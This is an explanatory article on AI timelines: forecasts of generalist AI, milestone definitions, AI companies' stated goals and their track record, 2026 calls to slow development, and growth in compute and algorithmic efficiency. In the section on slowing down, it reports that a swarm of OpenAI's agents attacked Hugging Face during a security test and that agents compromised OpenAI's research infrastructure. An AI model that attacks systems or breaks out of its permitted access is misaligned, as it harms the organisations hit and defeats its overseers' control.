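# AI companies' plans to automate cognitive work, and what scaling trends imply for timelines

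## The forecast and its terms

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a defined level of ability, usually the level at which it could do most cognitive work. Several companies say they are trying to reach that level, and they have begun to use AI systems for parts of their own research. The timing therefore matters to governments and employers as well as researchers.

One prominent estimate comes from a group that includes Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the neural-network methods behind current AI, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (October 2023), they wrote that "we must take seriously the possibility" that generalist AI will outperform people in many critical domains "within this decade or the next". Generalist AI here means systems that match or exceed people across most cognitive work. The revised version,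 *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, kept the same window, which runs to about the end of 2039.

The authors attach no probability to the claim, and they concede that current systems lack important capabilities and that nobody knows how long those will take to develop. They argue for preparing early because they think being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon. A reader can accept that argument and still think the event fairly unlikely by 2039.

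### The argument behind the date

The estimate rests on four premises, and a different kind of evidence bears on each.

Companies are trying to build generalist AI. Bengio and colleagues describe a race between them, citing how OpenAI and DeepMind present their missions. Such statements show what the companies intend and, to some extent, where money will go, but they cannot show that the goal is within reach.

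The companies can also pay for much larger systems. The usual measure of size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In 2023 the group judged that technology companies had enough cash to scale up the latest training runs by 100 to 1,000 times. It based this on Alphabet's cash and the cost of training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Alphabet, Google's parent company, held $113.8 billion in cash and short-term securities at the end of 2022. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, or more than $100 million for the whole process according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A thousandfold increase would have taken between a little under half and nearly nine-tenths of Alphabet's cash. The comparison leaves out whether a developer could get the necessary chips, electricity and training data.

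The group's paper in *Science* also gave growth rates. Spending on leading models was tripling every year. At that pace, a hundredfold increase takes a little over four years and a thousandfold increase a little over six. Each year, chips also became 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Multiplying the three rates (3 × 1.4 × 2.5) gives roughly tenfold annual growth in effective compute, which counts efficiency gains as extra operations. The rate for algorithms came from a study of computer vision, so applying it to language models is an assumption. Records of spending, chip production and training runs can show whether growth has continued at that pace since.

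The next premise is that AI speeds up AI research. The group's examples were assistants that help programmers write code, models that help produce training data, and software that helps design chips. Few people would dispute the premise in that weak form. The date depends on the size of the effect. A tool that saves each programmer an hour a week changes little, whereas systems that build their own successors could bring the date forward by years. Evidence about the size of the effect comes from trials that compare people working with and without AI, and from data inside the labs.

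Finally, the group see no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level. Computers already outperform people at strategy games and at predicting how proteins fold. Software can also act faster than people, absorb more knowledge and run as millions of copies. These points support the view that AI could surpass people, but they don't show when that might happen, and success in narrow domains is weak evidence about general ability.

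Someone could accept all four premises and still not expect generalist AI until 2070. Together, the premises make it likely that the inputs to AI will grow and that no known barrier stands in the way. Most of the serious disagreement about dates is over whether more computing power and faster research will supply the missing capabilities, which the premises do not establish.

The most direct evidence on the forecast comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers increasingly use them to test agents, which are AI models that take many steps on their own to finish a task, using tools such as a code editor. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that benchmark results often seem to overstate practical usefulness, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. They also think progress up to 2030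 could plausibly slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically. Bengio, who chaired the report, has evidently not become associated with a narrower claim than the 2023 one.

### Five milestones

People who give different dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) may have different events in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, lists a range of definitions. OpenAI's charter ties the term to "most economically valuable work". Dan Hendrycks and co-authors compare AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, and in 2025 they scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 57%. But definitions account for only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organisation, often reach very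 different conclusions.

Forecasters who want a checkable answer define the event more precisely. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of AI progress, largely replaces the term AGI with two milestones, an automated coder and an automated AI researcher (termed a "superhuman AI researcher"). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's views on AI that outperforms professionals in all non-physical jobs. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour in its survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The table runs roughly from the easiest milestone to the hardest.

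| Milestone | What AI must be able to do | Limit on cost or resources |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace an AI company's entire coding staff | 5% of the company's computing power |
| Automated AI researcher | Do all of an AI company's software research, with judgement equal to the top human researcher's | 1% of the company's computing power for research, 5% for coding |
| AI that beats professionals in all non-physical jobs | In every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks | Up to five times the cost of human labour |
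| High-level machine intelligence | Accomplish every task better than human workers, unaided | Cheaper than human workers |
| Full automation of labour | Carry out every occupation better than human workers, unaided | Cheaper than human workers |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has a plainer test for the automated coder, which is whether the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could pass this test while its engineers still contributed something. It would also need people for what the forecasters call research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. An automated AI researcher has that skill and, by definition, also qualifies as an automated coder.

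Outperforming professionals in every desk job is a much broader requirement, though it is easier in one respect, because the bar is the 90th percentile of each profession rather than its best member. The AI Futures Project uses a similar milestone that compares AI with top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Under its precise definition, the system could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation, given the resources of a large technology company.

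The definition of high-level machine intelligence includes physical work, since "every task" covers tasks such as wiring a house. It is also stricter about cost. A system that did all desk work superbly but cost three times a person's wage would meet the institute's definition but not this one. The core wording comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an earlier survey with 352 respondents. In the later survey, Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore aspects of work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

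The survey's respondents expect full automation of labour about seventy years after machines can do every task. In principle, the two should almost coincide, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or almost every job. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap, but they suspect that much of it comes from how the questions were framed.

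Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors forecast a less demanding event than those in the bottom three rows of the table. They wrote of "many critical domains", a condition that could be met by systems that still fail at much ordinary work. Their forecast is therefore compatible with one that puts high-level machine intelligence in the 2040s.

### Capability and deployment

A machine may be able to do a job for years before anyone uses it to do so. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when it is widely used in products and workflows; and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. Productivity gains across American manufacturing took two to four decades to appear after factories began to adopt electric power. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two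 months of its launch. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

Most of the milestones above concern capability. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" when forecasting both high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour. They counted a narrower task, such as folding laundry, as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year, if it chose to. Summaries often miss this distinction. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of their text and then checked it, say that full automation of labour requires economic deployment, a requirement the survey question expressly excludes. Some respondents may have made the same mistake.

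The Forecasting Research Institute's question is closer to asking about deployment. Its definition requires a commercially available system, and it asked when more than half of its own panel would agree that such a system exists. The panel could take some time to agree after the first capable system appears.

### Reading a timeline

Strictly, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date of a milestone. The median is the year by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of arriving. The quartiles are the years for 25% and 75%, so half of the probability lies between them and a quarter lies after the later one.

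Many forecasts also assume that the event will happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, she expects it around 2042, with quartiles of 2034 and 2060. Multiplying her conditional probability for each date by 0.8 gives her overall probability that the milestone arrives by that date.

| By the end of | Chance, assuming arrival before 2100 | Overall chance |
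|---|---|---|
| 2034 | 25% | 20% |
| 2042 | 50% | 40% |
| 2051 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2060 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

This forecaster's overall median is 2051, and she thinks it more likely than not that the milestone won't be reached by the end of 2042. A headline reporting "median 2042" would therefore be accurate but misleading.

The Forecasting Research Institute published a forecast of this form. The experts' median answer was an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it does, their median date was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Multiplying the 80% by the 25% chance that the lower quartile represents gives about a 20% chance by 2039. This is approximate, because the institute took the median of each answer separately, and possibly no single expert holds that combination of views. But a 20% chance by 2039, for a stricter milestone than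 Bengio's group had in mind, is high enough to take seriously.

Timelines also tend to be lopsided. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The median is five years after the 10% date but more than fifty years before the 90% date. Citing only the median leaves out the possibility that progress stalls for decades.

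For this reason Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends quoting two points of a distribution instead of the median, such as the years by which the probability reaches 20% and 80%. He also wants surveys to show how far the experts disagree, which a combined curve hides. If one person says 10% and another says 90%, the average is 50%, which neither believes. When Adamczewski pooled the 2023 survey's answers on tasks and occupations, the median expert gave a 20% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048, while the middle half of the experts ranged from 1% to 60%.

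Some forecasts also make assumptions about the world. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption when they dated high-level machine intelligence, but not when they dated full automation of labour. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project said its dates assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government stepping in to slow it. To turn such a date into a prediction, readers have to add whatever delay they expect from regulation, war or a financial crash.

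## What AI companies say they are building, and by when

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published dates for what they are trying to build. Few of those dates are for AGI itself, and some of the targets are much easier to reach than others.

### Definitions and deadlines

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The closest of the five milestones is AI that beats professionals in all non-physical jobs, but it only roughly matches this definition. The charter's definition covers most work rather than all non-physical jobs, and it doesn't exclude physical work. It also sets no limit on cost and doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform. The charter gives no date for AGI and describes the timeline as uncertain.

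OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also uses a vaguer definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't correspond to any particular milestone. In *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), heise online reported that AGI was less prominent in the new principles Altman published in April 2026 than in the company's charter.

OpenAI has set deadlines for automating its own research. In autumn 2025 it announced the goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is a less demanding milestone than the automated coder, because a company with such an intern would still need engineers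 to direct it.

OpenAI's 2028 target may be easier to reach than the similar-sounding milestone of an automated AI researcher, because OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision and doesn't set a standard for the system's judgement.

Anthropic mostly writes about "powerful AI" instead of AGI. In a statement on the February 2025 Paris AI summit, Anthropic said it expected AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, uses the phrase for systems with Nobel-level ability in many fields that can work autonomously. This description is closest to the AI Futures Project's milestone for AI that matches top experts.

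In January 2026, Amodei still expected such systems within a year or two, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He wrote that AI would be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years if the exponential trend continued, which he said was not certain. That description is close to high-level machine intelligence, which also requires the machine to be cheaper than a person.

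Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, made a forecast in May 2026 that is easier to check. He gave a better than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to another *Behind the Curtain* column from Axios (2026). This would be a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little or no human work. A model that did this well would probably count as an automated AI researcher, but one that only repeated a known training recipe would not.

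Other developers have stated testable goals less consistently. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind chose as their threshold AI that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and thought it plausible that such systems would exist by 2030. This threshold resembles the milestone for desk jobs, but it sets a higher percentile and is less strict about which tasks the AI must cover. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that year of bringing "personal superintelligence" to everyone. Elon Musk founded xAI, now part of SpaceX, with the stated aim of understanding the universe. An outsider could not check whether either company had reached its goal.

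### What a stated goal is evidence of

A company's goals are fairly good evidence of where its money and staff will go. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes the company could make its models better at mathematical research by concentrating on it (*An Alien Mind*, 2026). But OpenAI does not prioritize this, because he and his colleagues consider recursive self-improvement and automated research on alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) more urgent. Choices like this probably affect the order in which milestones arrive. If the leading companies focus on automating AI research, they are likely to automate it before plumbing or nursing.

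The founders' optimism is weak evidence that they will succeed, because people who doubt that AGI is feasible rarely start companies to build it. Founders also gain from sounding optimistic, since investors pay more for a company that may soon automate most work. In June 2026, Anthropic published an account of how AI was speeding up the company's research, about a week after confidentially filing for a stock-market listing. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the timing made some observers suspect hype. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

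Some incentives favour caution instead. A company that forecasts very powerful AI gives legislators a reason to regulate it. Hashim and colleagues describe Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the labs, and a revised federal bill that treats recursive self-improvement as a source of catastrophic risk. A company that has predicted a danger in writing will also find it harder to persuade a court that the harm was unforeseeable. Customers can object too, as some startups did when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to slow down (Hornstein, *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*).

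But alarming forecasts can also be good for business. When Amodei asked in June 2026 for mandatory testing of advanced models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would call the request marketing, or an attempt to lock in Anthropic's dominance. Strict rules cost a large company less, relative to its revenue, than they cost a small rival. Because companies have incentives in both directions, readers can't apply a standard correction to a company's predicted date.

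OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, has not responded to Anthropic's forecasts the way its charter implies it should. The charter pledges that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Amodei's January 2026 forecast would meet that condition if OpenAI believed it. Yet Nolan reported that in June the two companies were still competing fiercely and racing each other to go public. OpenAI may doubt the forecast, doubt that Anthropic is the kind of project the charter describes, or not feel bound by a pledge from 2018.

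### How past predictions turned out

The best-known test of these forecasts is Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. He did not specify whose code he meant.

If Amodei meant all the code in the world, he was badly wrong. After the six months had passed, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to judge the forecast. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of industry surveys is poor evidence for the exact figures, but Amodei later defended the forecast only for Anthropic and some companies it works with.

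About seven months after the forecast, an analyst at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined this narrower version in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, drawing on Amodei's public remarks and on private conversations with Anthropic's staff. The analyst estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the company's merged code, which is code that engineers have accepted into a shared codebase. A minority of teams were at around 90%. Including scripts that someone runs once and discards would bring the company's overall share closer to 90%, but people don't usually count those scripts when they talk about how much code an engineer writes.

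Amodei had told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this to "on many teams" when the interviewer checked. News reports repeated the unqualified claim. The Redwood analyst concluded that the prediction was probably false, and that Amodei's offhand claims deserve little trust unless Anthropic backs them with something official and precise.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude's share of merged code was more than 80% as of May, fourteen months after the forecast. The true share is probably higher, because the company cannot trace every line and some of the remainder is code that other software generated. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code. So even at Amodei's company, the change probably took about twice as long as his outer limit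 of six months.

Amodei was right about the direction and size of the change, but it took at least twice as long as he predicted. Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code. A more cautious forecast of 10%, made in March 2025, would have been off by about forty percentage points that autumn, roughly as much as Amodei's. By the following May, the cautious forecast would have been off by at least seventy points, while Amodei's was off by less than ten.

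The Redwood analyst guessed that even if the forecast had come true and AI were writing 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its intern goal on time, "according to our measurements". It also reported in the post that, over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that an AI classifier judged successful. These interventions don't count against the intern, because OpenAI defines it as working under human direction.

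The definition also lacks a success rate, so a system could meet it whether it finished three-day tasks a third of the time or nearly always. OpenAI's agents clearly do much of the work the company had described, but OpenAI wrote the definition, chose the measurements and judged the result. The same will be true in March 2028 unless OpenAI agrees on a test with outsiders beforehand.

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI is still unresolved. The company said only that it would "possibly" arrive in 2026 or 2027, so the forecast would not be strictly wrong if both years passed without it. Only the latest date, 2030, is definite enough to be proven wrong. The Redwood analyst worried that Anthropic would be slow to revise the earlier dates if they began to look wrong.

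### Calls to slow down

In 2026 people at the same companies began to argue that progress should be slower. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. It thought a pause by one company alone would mainly change who was in the lead. The condition was convenient for Anthropic because there was no such agreement to join. Nolan pointed out that in February Anthropic had dropped its central safety pledge not to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone".

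In July, during a security test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. In response, it paused some of its training. Pachocki published his essay in September. He had a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until governments or auditors could enforce shared safety standards.

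Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly was that people will need them to defend against other AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, found this circular because it makes more powerful AI the answer to the dangers of powerful AI. Pachocki does reject racing at all costs and wants a mix of slower development and faster safety research, but he doesn't say how much slower development should be.

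The following week, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that the swarm attack on Hugging Face had persuaded him that a more capable swarm, if as badly aligned, could do catastrophic damage, possibly within six to twelve months.

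Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, to verify its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't itself slow anything. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

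Within nine hours, the heads of the main American rivals had publicly endorsed the essay. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who agreed with the direction but thought the details were unsettled. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by someone else. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeals were just another attempt at "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

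Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. In October, Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed for the speed of development. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would find it difficult to get every developer to accept one.

Anthropic took up something like Sacks's dare. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.) He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the files that contain what it has learned, and was not responding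 to an incident.

A delay like this is better evidence of what a company believes than an essay is, because the company has to give something up. It suggests that Anthropic's leaders take their own warnings seriously, though they could still be wrong about how soon powerful AI will arrive.

### What OpenAI's restrictions did to its computing

OpenAI has published figures on reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. The figures show what happened inside the company when it restrained itself.

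On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it uses for training. It then restored the service with much tighter restrictions. Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment stopped for two weeks, and the computing power used for this kind of training fell sharply. Some work resumed under stronger controls. Until 6 August, OpenAI used most of the reinforcement learning on Astra, its newest class of models, to test the new safety and security measures.

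The second restriction applied only to Astra. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and OpenAI began to require more secure research environments for work on it. Over the following week, Astra's allocation of computing time fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

These percentages imply that total computing time fell by only about 2%. The other models gained 85% of what Astra lost, or about 50% of Astra's earlier allocation (0.85 × 59.2%). Since this increased their computing time by 17.2%, they must already have been using almost three times as much as Astra. If the total was 100 units before the restriction, Astra's use dropped from about 25 units to 10 and the other models' rose from about 75 to 87.

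OpenAI interprets this as substitution, and some researchers told the company that they had found other uses for computing time they could no longer use on Astra. It concludes more generally that computing power "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses" when a company restricts one of them. The data cover a single week and only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed, so they don't show what happened to its computing as a whole. They also measure computing time rather than progress. The restriction may have slowed progress by more than 2% if experiments on older models teach researchers less about the newest one, or by very little if the lessons carry over.

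The July shutdown reduced the total amount of reinforcement learning, whereas the August restriction mostly moved it to other models. A rule that applies to one dangerous model may therefore delay that model without much delaying the research that leads to its successors. In a September post, written after both measures, OpenAI kept its March 2028 deadline for the automated AI researcher.

### How much delay to expect

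So far the companies have announced delays of weeks, while most forecasts of AGI span years or decades. Amodei wants longer delays because he thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

But his own reasoning makes that hard to achieve without China. Amodei accepts that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him putting this lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. By his account, American companies could therefore safely slow down by about a year at most, the bottom of the range he hopes for. White reported that China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September essay by accusing American organisations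 of "fearmongering".

Some critics think even two years would be too little. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an international agreement. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI's leaders also intend to keep going. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but proposed limits on how far superintelligence should exceed people.

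## Growth in computing power, spending and efficiency

Delays of a few weeks matter little if the resources behind AI keep growing at their recent pace. The main resources are computing power, training data and better methods. They are easier to project than AI's abilities because companies plan chip factories and data centres years ahead. Forecasting those abilities also requires knowing how much the extra resources will improve them.

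### What more computing buys

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Their errors fall in a regular way as they grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known formula for this, a scaling law, in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error when it predicts text. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A describes how much error comes from the model being too small, and α describes how quickly that error shrinks as N grows. B and β do the same for the error that comes from too little data, which shrinks as D grows. Hoffmann's team estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34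 and β at 0.28.

The paper's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it an error of about 1.94, of which 0.25 is avoidable. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so making both the model and the dataset 3.2 times larger takes ten times the compute. That lowers the error by 0.072. A second drop of 0.072 takes a further 35-fold increase in compute, and a third takes a further 3,500-fold increase, both approximate. Proportionally, each tenfold increase in compute removes a little under 30% of the remaining avoidable error. Either way, steady improvement requires exponential growth in compute.

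Bengio and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report* that scaling laws have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but that they are observed regularities that could break down at larger scales. The laws also describe errors in predicting text, and the formula doesn't link a given level of error to the ability to do an accountant's job. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as scaling laws predicted. Some abilities also appear suddenly. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

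Developers have since found two other ways to use computing power. One is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check, such as mathematics problems and computer programs. The other is to let a model compute for longer while answering, so that it can reason at length or compare several attempts. Reasoning models combine the two. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that on some benchmarks they were as big an improvement as the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI.)

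These methods have made a model's quality depend less on the size of its training run. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. AI companies also spent heavily on experiments to find better ways to train models before committing to larger runs, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But as of early 2026, most of the evidence that reasoning methods work came from mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

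### How fast the inputs are growing

Most of the estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November. The figure for running agents comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

| Input | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | Since 2020 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | Recent trend |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 1.49× | Since 2023 |
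| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6× | Year to mid-2026 |

The first three rows are consistent, because spending 3.5 times as much on chips that are 1.49 times as cost-effective buys about 5.2 times as much computing power.

Growth in chip sales has slowed from about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy hardware after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI found signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold over the same year, and the capacity to run agents has grown faster, largely because newer chips are better suited to the work. Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow. For a company that wants agents to do its research, this capacity may matter as much as the size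 of its largest training run.

Training compute has grown faster than chip production partly because training runs have become longer. The length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, since better chips and methods appear before they finish, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then slow from a factor of 5 a year to about 3.6.

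### Efficiency and effective compute

Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less training compute, but researchers disagree widely about how much less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several estimates, including one from a study of 231 language models in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.7-fold gain each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold a year. Its estimate for only the models with the best algorithms is ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40.

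The highest of these estimates, about 60-fold a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. This estimate measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Catching up can be easier than advancing the frontier, partly because a new model can learn from the outputs of older ones.

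In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is that AI models become 10 times as efficient each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Ho finds the tenfold estimate hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold annual gains would make the newer model about a million times as efficient, yet their algorithms look fairly similar. He suspects that much of the gain came from better training data.

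Another explanation is that some improvements matter more in larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found in experiments that transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs, an older kind of network, at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. It attributes most of the efficiency gains up to 2023 to the switch to transformers and to Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data. This attribution relies on extrapolating about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, so the exact shares are doubtful. If the pattern holds, though, efficiency gains would also slow when compute stops growing.

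If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, effective compute, the product of the two, grows 50-fold a year, or 125,000-fold over three years. The low and high ends of Ho's range for efficiency growth give three-year increases of 1,000-fold and almost 16 million-fold. The low end is equivalent to tenfold annual growth in effective compute, the rate implied by the 2024 paper from Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors. That rate now looks cautious, but the uncertainty is far too large to predict from effective compute alone when a milestone will be reached.

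### Did training runs grow 100 to 1,000 times?

Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors judged that companies could afford to scale up the latest training runs by 100 to 1,000 times. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, in the middle of Epoch AI's range of 1 to 4 × 10^25 for models of similar scale. The largest training run with a reasonably firm estimate is xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 operations, about 25 times as many as GPT-4.

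More recent training runs were probably larger. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, was trained with 1.3 × 10^27 operations, 65 times as many as GPT-4. It projects 2 × 10^28 by 2028, about a thousand times as many as GPT-4. These are an outsider's calculations, since Anthropic does not publish the figure.

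If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year, training runs would have passed 100 times GPT-4's compute in early 2026. Either a developer has passed that level without outsiders noticing, or growth has recently been slower than the trend since 2020. Ho thought in February that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

The claim about affordability has held up better. According to Bengio and colleagues, a frontier training run cost about $500 million by early 2026, ten times the estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, nearly half the cash that Alphabet held when the group made its estimate. Companies could have paid for larger runs, but they used most of their computing power for experiments, serving customers and other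 work.

### Power, chips and data

Bengio and colleagues think training compute can keep growing fivefold a year until about 2030. They give the total increase as 125-fold in one place and 3,000-fold in another, which correspond to three and five years of growth. Four years of growth, from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, would be a 625-fold increase.

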